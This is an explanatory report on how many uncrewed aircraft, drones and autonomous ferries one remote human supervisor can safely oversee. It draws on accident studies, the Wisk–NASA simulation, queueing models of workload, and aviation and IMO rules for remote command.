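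The human-error share could have risen without crews getting worse, because engineers had fixed many of the Predator's early equipment faults, leaving fewer accidents with other causes. But Nullmeyer also reported a rising accident rate, and Herz complained that the Air Force was sending pilots to war with the bare minimum of training. The share also depends on how investigators assign blame. The Nogales crash could count as human error because of the skipped checklist or as a design failure because of the lever.

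Williams's comparison of two Army drones provides the best evidence on automatic landing. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter by hand, using a controller like a hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, the left and right controls were reversed from the pilot's point of view. Human factors contributed to 15 of the Hunter's 32 accidents (47 per cent). The Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically, and human factors contributed to 5 of its 24 accidents (21 per cent).

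Ten of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents happened while the outside pilot was taking off or landing. Without those ten, human factors would have accounted for 5 of 22 accidents, or 23 per cent, almost the same share as the Shadow's. This suggests that automation removed a large group of human errors, although the two aircraft differed in other ways. It does not show that the Shadow crashed less often, because Williams did not compare accidents per flight hour. The automatic landing system also caused some accidents when it failed.

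### Aircraft that fly themselves

The accident rates are a poor guide to how often a self-flying airliner would crash. Armed forces accept drone losses that no airline carrying passengers could accept. The border agency could not certify to the FAA that its Predator B was airworthy, and the FAA temporarily waived the requirement. Many drone accidents also came from steering by hand, which an incident manager would not do.

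The Nogales accident is more relevant because the pilot did not lose control through poor handling. He moved to another desk, misread a fault and sent the aircraft into its automatic fallback. A supervisor without a control stick could do the same. The fallback was too simple, since it was designed for an aircraft with its engine running and could not reopen the fuel valve. The NTSB asked for a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, either automatically or by satellite. A self-flying airliner would need to restart an engine by itself, and with passengers aboard it could not use a fallback route that ends in a crash on empty land.

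Remote crews can also cope well with a failure. In August 2025, a damaged wire interrupted the fuel supply to an MQ-9 over the Middle East and stopped its engine. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the crew tried more than once to restart it, declared an emergency and chose an isolated patch of ground that appeared flat. *US destroyed a lost Predator drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) says the aircraft glided for nearly ten minutes before the forced landing. The crew knew what had failed, still had a link and could fly the aircraft by hand. A supervisor like Wisk's could have chosen the landing place, but the automation would have had to do the flying.

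Cummings sees robotaxi companies repeating many of the military's early mistakes. Operators hoping to save money may find the NTSB's advice on staffing the hardest to accept. The board doubted that one pilot was enough for one drone, because an emergency could quickly overload that person, and asked the border agency to keep a back-up pilot or someone equally capable readily available.

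## One supervisor for several aircraft

An operator saves very little money if each remote supervisor looks after only one aircraft, as NASA's planners found when they estimated the cost of their ground co-pilots. Companies therefore want each supervisor to oversee several aircraft, even though the NTSB doubted after the Nogales crash that one pilot was enough for a single drone. Wisk wants one supervisor for every three of its air taxis, and it tested that ratio with NASA in 2026.

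### The Wisk and NASA simulation

On 15 July, Wisk (2026) announced a simulation in which one supervisor oversaw three air taxis on set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 55 kilometres apart in the San Francisco Bay Area. For the simulation, engineers linked the company's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to Future Flight Central, a NASA facility that simulates an airport at full scale with a 360-degree view.

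The flights followed instrument flight rules, under which pilots navigate by instruments and controllers keep aircraft apart. Live air traffic controllers handled the air taxis alongside conventional traffic, using their existing tools and procedures. The supervisor therefore had to answer the controllers for three flights, each of which would normally have its own crew.

Wisk and NASA together wrote scenarios that included normal flights and contingencies. Wisk calls some of the contingencies worst cases but does not list them. The researchers recorded how quickly supervisors responded to controllers, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured workload with two standard questionnaires. Supervisors rated several kinds of load, such as mental demand and time pressure, on NASA's Task Load Index, and their spare capacity on the Bedford scale.

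Wisk has published this design but no results, such as response times, workload scores or error counts. Its announcement also omits the number of supervisors who took part. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) described the same set-up two weeks later, also without results. Wisk claims that the simulation substantiates the feasibility of its ratio, but nobody outside the project can check this until the data are public.

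Average workload would not be enough to establish whether one person can supervise several aircraft, because a supervisor could report a comfortable average and still have neglected two aircraft for several minutes while dealing with a fault on the third. The most useful results would be what happened to those two aircraft and how supervisors coped when a contingency followed a long quiet period.

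### What Wisk leaves to the supervisor

Task by task, Wisk divides the work between aircraft and supervisor as follows.

| Task | Aircraft | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a flight | Carries out the take-off | Initiates the flight |
| Following the route | Navigates and flies | Monitors |
| Avoiding other traffic | Detects it and keeps clear | No routine part |
| Responding to a system failure | Responds to most failures | Can order an immediate precautionary landing |
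| Dealing with air traffic control | Flies the new route | Talks to the controllers and sends the new route |
| Finding that a landing site has closed | Flies to the alternative | Sends the aircraft there |

Other staff in the operations centre look after passengers, the fleet and the ground crew, so the supervisor's most regular task is likely to be talking to controllers. This work grows with every aircraft added.

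Wisk argues that its design is a modest step because computers already perform about 93 per cent of the functions on a commercial airliner. It does not explain how it counted them. A count also does not show how hard the remaining seven per cent are, and Bainbridge argued that designers tend to leave people the hardest functions.

Wisk has tested its supervisor's screens with pilots and non-pilots. One round of tests examined how a person supervising several aircraft handled several route changes from air traffic controllers. The company has disclosed only that some of the approaches it tried improved performance significantly and others moderately.

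### A drone supervisor in Dallas

Companies that deliver parcels and food by drone already run their fleets this way. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review profiled Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot in command at the delivery company Flytrex (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). He works from an operations centre, where he monitors up to ten six-rotor drones in the air at once as they carry orders to homes and businesses within three miles.

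Wischnewsky monitors the drones rather than steering them. He follows their progress through satellite positioning, lasers and other sensors, and steps in when something goes wrong. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and he brought it back safely. A supervisor with ten drones can do this reliably only if an alarm sounds or he happens to be looking at the right one.

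Flytrex requires its supervisors to hold an FAA drone pilot's certificate and complete an FAA-approved course lasting several weeks, so that they can take over a drone if necessary. Wischnewsky was also training as a commercial pilot when he applied. In 2021, the FAA allowed UPS's drone subsidiary to use remote pilots without a commercial pilot's certificate. According to AIN (2021), this could set a precedent for an industry that expected to struggle to recruit trained staff.

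The number of drones per supervisor at Flytrex has risen quickly. In 2019 the company had one person for each drone. Its chief executive at the time, Yariv Bash, expected one person eventually to manage a dozen, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). He also said that a human would have to pay attention throughout every flight for at least the next decade. Seven years later, a supervisor with ten drones cannot give each one continuous attention.

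Supervisors at Wing, the drone company owned by Alphabet, are even less involved in the flying. They watch icons on a map, with no joystick or live camera feed, and seldom intervene, according to How-To Geek's *Take a Look Inside a Delivery Drone Command Center*. From one centre in the Dallas area, they oversee flights as far away as Australia. Wing can send a ground team to move a drone, but no such team could reach an aircraft in trouble over an ocean.

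Such high ratios are possible partly because software does work that would otherwise require constant attention. Flytrex and other companies share their drones' planned flights through an automated traffic service. Flytrex reported nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month in a company announcement (*Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries*, sUAS News, 2026), which is too many for a person to check for conflicts by eye.

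Manna, an Irish drone company, keeps every safety function on the aircraft. Its founder, Bobby Healy, says in KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026) that networks can never be reliable enough for such functions. If Manna's design works as he describes, a slow response from the supervisor or a lost link should delay a delivery rather than cause a collision.

### The ratios regulators allow

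The basic American rule for small drones forbids a pilot to command more than one at a time, but the FAA waives it for some operators. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* allows Wing's pilots to operate several at once.

Limits elsewhere are lower than Flytrex's peak of ten. FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) lets one pilot fly up to three crop-spraying drones at once without a separate observer. The drones, made by the Texas company Hylio, each weigh more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The pilot may fly them at night but must keep them in sight, according to *UAS “Advanced Operations” Exemptions* (2024) by NAAA, which represents American agricultural pilots.

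Police in Las Vegas received permission in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee four Skydio drones. The FAA later simplified the process and approved twelve more public safety agencies, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*. A police pilot might send a second drone to replace one with a low battery and let the first fly home by itself.

These ratios are poor evidence of how many aircraft a person can handle in general, because a number that is safe for one job may be too high, or needlessly low, for another. A farmer's drones spray a field within sight, police drones may circle an emergency for a long time, and a delivery drone makes a short trip along a planned route.

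### Calculating a fan-out

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle, depends on how long each can manage alone and how long it takes to help one. The simplest formula is:

fan-out = (unattended time + handling time) / handling time

Suppose an aircraft can fly for 30 minutes without help and then needs three minutes of the supervisor's time. The fan-out is (30 + 3) / 3, or 11. The supervisor helps one aircraft at a time while the other ten fly unattended, and reaches each one just as its 30 minutes end.

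This works only if each aircraft needs help just as the supervisor finishes with another. Real calls for help come irregularly, so two may arrive together and leave the supervisor idle afterwards. The supervisor cannot use that idle time for later calls, and at a fan-out of 11 has no spare time to catch up.

The standard single-server queue, a model also used for shop tills and telephone lines, allows for irregular calls. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that handling times vary randomly around an average, and that one person deals with one call at a time. If λ is the number of calls per minute and μ is the number the supervisor could handle per minute, the mean wait before help begins is:

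mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Suppose each aircraft calls about every 30 minutes and each call takes three minutes on average. Five aircraft then produce one call every six minutes, so λ is 1/6 per minute and μ is 1/3 per minute. The mean wait is (1/6) / (1/3 × 1/6), or three minutes. With eight aircraft, it is 12 minutes.

| Aircraft | Time the supervisor is busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait over ten minutes |
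|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 per cent | 1.3 minutes | 3 per cent |
| 5 | 50 per cent | 3 minutes | 9 per cent |
| 8 | 80 per cent | 12 minutes | 41 per cent |
| 10 or more | All of it | Keeps growing | Nearly all, in the end |

The wait for the supervisor rises much faster than the number of aircraft. Going from five aircraft to eight adds 60 per cent to the work but quadruples the wait, because the supervisor has less free time to clear a queue.

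The figures are sensitive to assumptions about when aircraft can make calls. The standard queue lets an aircraft make further calls while it is waiting, as it might if controllers kept sending it instructions. If each aircraft makes no new call until someone has dealt with its last one, the mean wait falls to 1.4 minutes with five aircraft and 3.3 with eight. With eleven it is 6.4 minutes, so the simple formula is still too optimistic.

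Other assumptions understate the wait for the supervisor. Suppose that one call in fifty is an emergency lasting half an hour, and that the others are short enough to keep the average at three minutes. For five aircraft, the mean wait in the standard queue then rises from three minutes to about five, although the total work is the same. Calls may also arrive together, because a storm or a network failure can affect many vehicles at once.

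A control centre can shorten the wait for urgent calls by answering them first. This requires the aircraft to classify urgency correctly, and it does not help when two urgent calls arrive together.

### Supervisors' workload in experiments

NASA has applied this kind of queue to radio calls. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) builds on an earlier experiment in which twelve licensed pilots managed simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. Each pilot had either four or twelve aircraft in the air. A northbound flight needed seven radio calls, including a request to cross the airspace around San Francisco's airport.

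With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. Even with four aircraft, they often used the wrong callsign or radio frequency. They responded faster by voice than by data-link text message, but made the most errors by voice. Neither method noticeably reduced their workload.

Saephan and Sadler worked out from the recordings that a call took about 14 seconds. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to twelve aircraft.

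| Air taxis | Time busy with radio calls | Mean wait before a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 per cent | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55 per cent | 17 seconds |
| 12 | 80 per cent | 56 seconds |

In one simulated run with twelve aircraft, the calls continued without a break for eleven and a half minutes. A real supervisor would be busier than the table suggests, because the model left out the time a pilot needs to switch between aircraft and included no failures or emergencies.

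Too little work can also be a problem. Saephan and Sadler cite research by Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in which people supervising several vehicles performed worse when they were busy less than 40 per cent of the time. Other research they cite suggests an upper limit of about 70 per cent of the time. A pilot supervising six to ten air taxis would stay within that range, counting only radio calls, but Saephan and Sadler say the same limits may not apply to teams supervising uncrewed aircraft.

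On the same route, a supervisor of three air taxis would spend only about a fifth of the time on radio calls. If the lower limit applies, supervisors working at Wisk's ratio could have too little to do on a quiet day and too much when two aircraft need help at once. Giving each supervisor more aircraft would reduce the boredom but increase the workload at busy moments.

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested what happens when several aircraft need attention at once. Fifteen experienced drone pilots each flew one, three and five simulated Reapers in separate 40-minute runs. They sent the aircraft to circle over targets and had to steer them away from other traffic when an alert sounded.

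The pilots kept the required separation in all but three of 265 staged conflicts. They lost it once when they had three aircraft, twice when they had five and never when they had one. The number of aircraft made no clear difference to how quickly the pilots responded to a single threat. But when two of their aircraft faced threats together, they usually dealt with the one already on their main display and took about 30 seconds to respond for the other, twice as long as when that second aircraft faced the only threat. Sometimes they did not notice the second threat until it set off a more urgent alarm.

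Performance suffered more on tasks without an alarm. Each aircraft had to circle its target for four or five minutes before moving on, and the pilot had to keep track of the time. Pilots with one aircraft overstayed by 16 seconds on average, those with three by 76 seconds and those with five by more than three and a half minutes. Pilots with several aircraft were also slower to return one to its route after avoiding traffic, often because they had turned to another and had no alert to remind them.

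Pilots in Monk and colleagues' study said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most. That matches Wisk's ratio, but these pilots had to set routes and avoid traffic themselves, while Wisk's aircraft would do both. Many of the pilots wanted automation for these tasks.

The number of interruptions may be a more useful measure of a supervisor's workload than the number of aircraft. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* reports research in which communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. A supervisor might find it easier to manage ten aircraft that seldom require communication than three in busy airspace. But the time spent on each emergency would still limit how many aircraft one person could supervise.

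### Sharing aircraft among a team

In *m:N operation*, a team of m people shares responsibility for a larger number, N, of aircraft. The team can move work from a busy member to one with time to spare, whereas a busy supervisor working alone can only make aircraft wait.

In the queue illustration, callers wait three minutes on average when two supervisors each handle five aircraft. If the supervisors pool all ten aircraft and whoever is free takes the next call, the average wait falls to one minute with the same staff and workload. This assumes that each supervisor can help any of the ten equally well and that switching between aircraft takes no time.

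Pooling is less effective in a serious emergency. NASA's ground co-pilot experiments suggested that a person helping a flight in trouble should have no other flights to look after. If one of the two supervisors takes on such a flight, the other is left with nine aircraft and is busy 90 per cent of the time. A centre therefore needs someone in reserve, and paying for that person reduces the saving.

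Information can also be lost in any transfer, as the wrongly set lever at Nogales showed. A supervisor might pass an aircraft to a colleague because it is about to land, has a fault, or is in airspace that has become crowded. Faults and crowding are likely to leave the least time for a proper briefing.

A working group sponsored by NASA is looking for the smallest team that can safely oversee a growing fleet without having too much or too little to do. Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes the group's plans for large simulations of how often people have to intervene. A company could use the simulations to assess its staffing before asking the FAA for approval. They will need realistic data on failures, which are scarce because the aircraft have barely begun to fly.

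### Who commands an aircraft with nobody aboard

American law gives the *pilot in command* final authority over a flight and direct responsibility for it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the rules as far as necessary, but may later have to explain why. Pritchett pointed out that a remote pilot who delegates the flying to a machine keeps this responsibility.

The power to break rules belongs to that individual, not to the company. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, Blanks, Cook and colleagues ask how that power would work when one person commands several flights, and whether a person who can never control the aircraft directly can still carry out a commander's duties. Both questions would apply to Wisk's supervisor. The paper leaves them open, and its contributors include staff from Wisk, Wing and NASA, so even the people building these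 systems consider the law unsettled.

One proposed solution is to decide in advance how an aircraft should break a rule in an emergency and have the regulator approve the response as a procedure. For example, an air taxi could be programmed to leave its cleared route if its battery began to overheat. This would work for foreseeable emergencies, but the commander's discretion matters most in unforeseen ones, such as the loss of all flight controls on United 232, for which the crew had no procedure.

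European regulators separate *control*, which a machine may exercise, from *command*. According to Blanks and colleagues, EASA's position is that "a human is always in command". That principle does not determine how many aircraft one person can command well.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs civil aviation, forbids an aircraft to fly without a pilot over another country unless that country gives special permission. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight whether or not that person is handling the controls. A supervisor in one country could therefore be responsible for a flight over another, but the airline would need permission from every country on the route.

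In 2025, the FAA proposed a different approach, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. It would place more responsibility on the operating company, which would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators instead of relying on a certificated pilot for each flight. The rule would not cover passenger flights. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which has been under government review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

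### How far this is from an airliner

Wisk's air taxi is at an early stage. Its second test aircraft took off vertically and hovered on its first flight, when the company had not yet tested the change from hovering to flying on its wings, according to Ryan in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing*. NASA has flown five drones together at its Langley centre in Virginia, but each drone had its own supervisor. Aerospace America reports that the researchers gave supervisors several aircraft at once only in simulations.

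An air taxi would also carry only four passengers on short trips, and it could land vertically, so it would seldom be far from a landing site. A delivery drone carries nobody and never goes more than a few miles from its base. By contrast, a supervisor's mistake with three full airliners could endanger several hundred people, possibly hours from a runway.

Airliners might need help less often, and the fan-out formula would then give a higher number of aircraft per supervisor. As another illustration, suppose each flight needs help once in five hours and each problem takes 20 minutes to handle. The formula gives a fan-out of 16. But even with only four airliners per supervisor, when one needs help there is nearly a one in five chance that another will need it before the first problem is over. An airline would need a second qualified person free to respond, and aircraft that could continue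 safely until that person understood the problem.

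## The Trondheim ferry and remote control of ships

A ferry on a city canal should be much easier to supervise remotely than an airliner. It moves at little more than walking pace, land is a minute or two away, and it can stop. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim has been developing such ferries since 2016. Its researchers have also run some of the few experiments on how well people ashore respond when a ship needs help.

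### A hundred metres of canal

NTNU's first prototype, milliAmpere, has been a test platform for several research projects since 2017, according to *milliAmpere* (Brekke, Eide and colleagues, 2022). Its successor, milliAmpere 2, is an electric ferry with room for 20 passengers. It finds its position by satellite, detects boats and quays with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and crosses and docks without anyone steering. The university presents such ferries as an alternative to bridges and tunnels, which are expensive and take up a lot of space, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU trials world's first urban autonomous passenger ferry*.

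In September and October 2022, members of the public could ride milliAmpere 2 across a 100-metre channel in Trondheim. Over three weeks it made almost 500 trips and carried more than 1,500 people, according to *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry*. New Atlas reported that the university limited the ferry to 12 passengers at a time, though the average trip carried about three.

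Safety operators travelled on the ferry, so the trial did not test whether someone ashore could run the service alone. It showed that the automation could keep up a short public service with a person standing by. Its safety is harder to judge, because the 500 crossings covered only about 50 kilometres. Even if every crossing had been completed without an accident, the true accident rate could, at the 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as one in 170 crossings, or one every few days on a busy ferry.

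Much of the data from the trial concerns the passengers. *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (2024) contains 884 questionnaire responses, collected before and after the ride, and 25 interviews about how safe, trustworthy and reliable people thought the ferry was. NTNU held a second public trial in the summer of 2024 and received another 146 responses. People who choose to board an experimental ferry probably trust it more than people who don't. The passengers were also judging a ferry with a safety operator aboard, and might have answered differently without one.

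### What an operator ashore would see

Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* describes a proposed control screen for the Trondheim ferry. The left side lists the steps of the crossing and how long each will take, so the operator might see that docking begins in 39 seconds. The right side shows the emergency commands. If someone falls overboard, the operator can stop the ferry and hold it in place, or let it drift with the current.

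The screen also shows the ferry's planned course for avoiding other boats. Suppose a boat approaches from the right, which gives it the right of way. The ferry's software plots a course that turns right and passes behind the boat, and the screen shows this course as a solid green line with a confidence score of 98. Dashed green lines mark other courses that the collision rules allow, while yellow and red lines mark courses that break them. The operator can click on a different course or, as a last resort, press a "manual" button and steer with a joystick.

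In the terms used earlier, clicking on a course is remote assistance and using the joystick is remote driving. The operator can see the ferry's plan before it acts, whereas the crew of Flight 447 had to infer what their automation had done from a list of disconnected systems. But a confidence score helps only if it falls when the software is wrong. If the camera system misclassifies a kayak as a wave, the software may give a wrong plan a high score.

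NTNU has also worked on replacing the physical cues that an operator loses ashore. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a remote workstation with a 225-degree display, sound that comes from the right direction, and controls that give tactile feedback. The university did not use this workstation in the 2022 trial.

### Thirty-two people at a simulated control desk

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report the experiment closest to an incident manager's job in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Thirty-two people supervised simulated vessels, and each had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to notice the event and take control without being asked.

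The researchers varied five conditions, each with two settings.

| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Video gamers or ship navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom changed, but performance changed only slightly |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time available to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 seconds |
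| Decision-support software | Available or not | Performance was worse without it |

Employers and designers control all three of the conditions that clearly hurt performance. They can give each operator fewer vessels, build automation that alerts operators earlier when they need to step in, and provide software that suggests what to do. Whom they recruit seems to matter less, at least in short simulated emergencies.

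The weak effect of waiting is the most surprising result, given how often researchers blame boredom for slow responses. But the longer wait was only 30 minutes, a sixteenth of an eight-hour shift. Bainbridge thought a motivated person could stay vigilant for about that long, so the wait ended roughly when she would have expected attention to start slipping.

The task may also partly explain the result for gamers, who practise reading a screen and reacting within a minute. Handling a longer emergency might depend more on a navigator's experience, such as knowing how a loaded ship behaves in a following sea or whether an anchor will hold in soft mud.

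Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, which matches the number of participants, so each comparison was probably between two groups of 16. Groups of that size can reveal a large difference but may easily miss a moderate one, so the study does not establish that gamers and navigators are equally good. The fixed order is also a limitation, because participants had already dealt with one problem by the time they had to spot one for themselves, and they may have been expecting another.

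The time an operator has in practice depends on the vessel. A small ferry at three knots travels about 30 metres in 20 seconds and 90 metres in a minute, which is almost the whole width of the Trondheim crossing. A cargo ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres in a minute and may need much longer to stop. Its automation would have to alert the operator several minutes ahead to give them a useful choice.

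Participants in two related simulator exercises reported a higher workload with three ships than with one. In the NTNU experiment, the extra vessels also made people worse at intervening. Part of this decline may come from having to recall what the vessel in trouble was doing. The simple fan-out formula leaves out this delay unless the handling time includes it.

### Navigators as back-ups

Navigators on partly automated ferries already do some of this work, though from the bridge. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Alsos, 2024) draws on interviews with five navigators aboard two such ferries and nine designers of the technology, and on observations aboard one ferry. The navigators described themselves as a back-up who took over when the situation seemed to require it. The designers regarded them as part of a larger control system and gave less weight to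 the skills and rules of thumb that navigators used on the spot.

This disagreement matters because a control centre would preserve only the parts of the navigators' work that its designers knew about. If a navigator habitually takes over early because a certain sailing boat tends to turn without warning, and nobody has recorded the navigator's habit, the designers will leave it out of the requirements for a remote workstation. Five navigators are too few to show how common such habits are, but enough to show that the designers had missed some of the work.

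Porathe gives an older example of knowledge that is hard to record. In the 1930s his great-grandfather captained a coastal steamer that passed the cliffs at Islandsberg, on Sweden's west coast. In a westerly storm, waves rolled in from the open sea and bounced back off the rock. A captain with enough nerve could find smooth water 40 to 50 metres from the cliff, where the two sets of waves cancelled each other out.

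Porathe would like a ship's software to hold this kind of experience, but he admits nobody yet knows whether it can. He also asks how long it would take an officer working ashore to forget how a large ship handles in heavy seas.

### A copy of the ship's decisions ashore

A ship that loses its link has to operate without help from its human supervisor. MUNIN, an earlier European project in which each operator would have watched up to six uncrewed ships, proposed that such a ship should stop. Porathe objects that stopping is sometimes wrong. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, the ship might as well stay on course until the link returns. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it should check for traffic, leave the lane, then hover or anchor and broadcast a recorded warning.

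This flexibility means the operator no longer knows what the ship is doing. Porathe's solution is to run an exact copy of the ship's decision software in the control centre. While the link works, both receive the same information from the ship's sensors, nearby vessels and traffic centres, so they should make the same decisions. When the link fails, the copy continues from the last known situation. The operator watches a simulation of what the ship is probably doing, perhaps with help from position signals picked up by other ships and coastal radio stations.

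The copy would be most useful when the link fails briefly in quiet waters. A ship on a steady course in open water will probably still be on it two minutes later. In a crowded harbour, another boat may turn as soon as the link fails, and the ship will react to a turn the copy cannot detect. Porathe himself expects the simulation to become obsolete soon.

A break in the link is harder still to handle when its cause is aboard the ship. If an electrical fire cuts both the ship's power and its link, the copy may show a healthy ship sailing towards the quay while the real one drifts. The screen would have to make clear that the picture is a guess and show how old the last real data are. Otherwise the copy could leave the operator more confident and less well informed than a blank screen would.

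Porathe also proposes a display that opens when the ship signals that it needs help. It would show the operator only the facts needed for that problem, the recommended action, the alternatives, and a countdown to when the ship will act by itself. The ship would always have a plan, which the operator could overrule, and would never suddenly hand over control the way the autopilot did on Flight 447.

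He intends this display for decisions that take about one to ten minutes, and would leave split-second decisions to the ship. By that standard, some of the emergencies in Veitch and colleagues' experiment, with 20 seconds to act, should never reach a person. The display also relies on the software to recognise and diagnose the problem. If the software misses it, no display opens, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the operator gets the wrong facts.

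All of this was a paper design. Porathe worked on it during the pandemic and could not interview operators or test it with them. He also left open whether the person or the computer should have the final say, since some ships have run aground because the officer on watch was asleep or drunk.

### Ferries and barges in service

The passenger ferries that now use such automation in regular service still have someone aboard. In Stockholm, the ferry company Torghatten runs MF Estelle on a 700-metre inner-city route, with automation from Zeabuz, which grew out of the Trondheim project. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) describe the ferry in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*. A single operator aboard starts the trip, and the ferry raises its ramp, crosses and docks by itself. Steerable thrusters at its four corners let it hold its position or move precisely towards the quay.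 The operator has windows on all sides, a chart overlaid with radar and lidar data, and manual controls.

Larger ferries also keep their crews. Bastø Fosen VI, a car ferry on the Oslofjord in Norway, began automatic crossings and dockings in 2020. Japan's Olympia Dream Seto carries cars and passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. It is part of MEGURI 2040, a Japanese project whose second stage included trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to the IMO's report of its May 2026 meeting.

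On inland waterways, remote operators often steer the vessels themselves. Seafar, a Belgian company, employs captains who steer barges from a control centre, usually with a smaller crew aboard. This saves some labour and helps with a shortage of captains, but a captain who steers one barge all day is a remote driver rather than an incident manager.

Some vessels operate without a crew aboard, though not with passengers. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026), Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, says that a small team ashore oversees several uncrewed vessels on coastal surveillance in the Middle East. The team watches the vessels and intervenes when necessary, so this is a working example of remote supervision.

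Haagensen gives no numbers for vessels per operator, interventions or accidents, and he has a business to promote. But he concedes that operating without a crew is in many ways more demanding. Nobody can walk over and fix a fault, so the company has to design the recovery in advance.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO also invites governments to apply the rules, as far as practicable, to ships below 500 gross tonnage (*International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, 2026). Because the code leaves out passenger ferries, Norway, Sweden and Japan each have to decide what their autonomous ferries may do.

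A binding version may take longer than planned. Members aim to adopt one by 2030 and have it take effect in 2032, but according to the IMO's meeting report, several delegations considered the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The binding rules are supposed to draw on several years of experience with the voluntary ones, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how to collect that experience.

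The master, who may work from a remote operations centre, should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Under the code, people should also be able to override automatic navigation immediately, using simple controls that are independent of the automatic system. This settles much of the question that Porathe left open.

Under the IMO's rule for cargo ships, the master should be aboard if anyone else is. This is a modest restriction for cargo ships, but if the IMO extended it to ferries, no ferry could carry passengers without a master aboard, and the main reason for a remote master would disappear. Even on cargo ships, the rule fits awkwardly with the duty to help people in distress. An uncrewed ship that rescues people should give them a way to talk to the control centre, but once they are aboard, the ship is carrying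 people without a master.

The code's main chapters set no limit on how many ships one master may command, and they allow a remote operations centre to run several. Such a centre needs a staffing document for each ship and an overall plan for dividing the work. Every government that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. If a centre approved for one ship wants to add a second, the government may have to reconsider whether the original staffing is still safe.

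The centre's screens should sort alarms by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alarms to another desk. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. This closely resembles NASA's dedicated assistance. A master with three ships would presumably have to hand the other two to new masters, who should have enough time to become fully familiar with each ship before taking responsibility for it. There may not be time for that in a fast-moving fire. The IMO considered rules on delegating a master's duties and decided it did not need separate ones yet.

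*Handovers and lost links.* Only one location should be able to control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which location has control. Control stations should also synchronise all necessary information when they transfer a ship. At Nogales, the two consoles did not match when the pilot moved from one to the other. Synchronisation could prevent this kind of fault if engineers applied it to physical levers as well as data. A ship that loses its link should enter a planned fallback state when necessary, and its anchor should work remotely or automatically in that state.

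Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training, so a company could not hire gamers solely because of Veitch and colleagues' results. But when an officer renews a certificate, a government may accept experience in a control centre in place of time at sea. An officer could then stay qualified for years without going to sea, and Porathe and Bainbridge expect skills to fade in this way.

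The code's most ambitious demand is that operators should always be able and prepared to take over automated functions without risk to the task, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. The code does not define "ample time". If it means as long as an operator needs, the automation must detect trouble early enough to allow that time. The evidence on surprise and divided attention also suggests that nobody can be fully prepared at every moment of a long shift.

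### Evacuating a ferry without a crew

Costa and colleagues staged an emergency on the ferry Estelle as if it had no crew. Stockholm has no control centre for the ferry, so the researchers covered the bridge windows and had an operator work there using only the camera images, a chart with lidar data and the thruster controls. Three Stockholm firefighters took part, and researchers played the passengers.

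First, a dummy fell overboard. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby while a passenger threw a lifebuoy and kept the dummy in sight. Divers recovered it. Then the researchers simulated a battery fire, with smoke on the passenger deck, and the operator talked the passengers through moving to the rescue boat. Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry, which began to drift towards an object. The operator anchored it remotely, and the firefighters towed it away.

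The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would normally need about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, and up to 45 minutes if crews were busy elsewhere. Until it arrived, passengers would have to evacuate themselves or wait, guided only by a voice from the control centre. On this ferry, somebody aboard would also have to start the firefighting system below deck, because the operator cannot activate it remotely.

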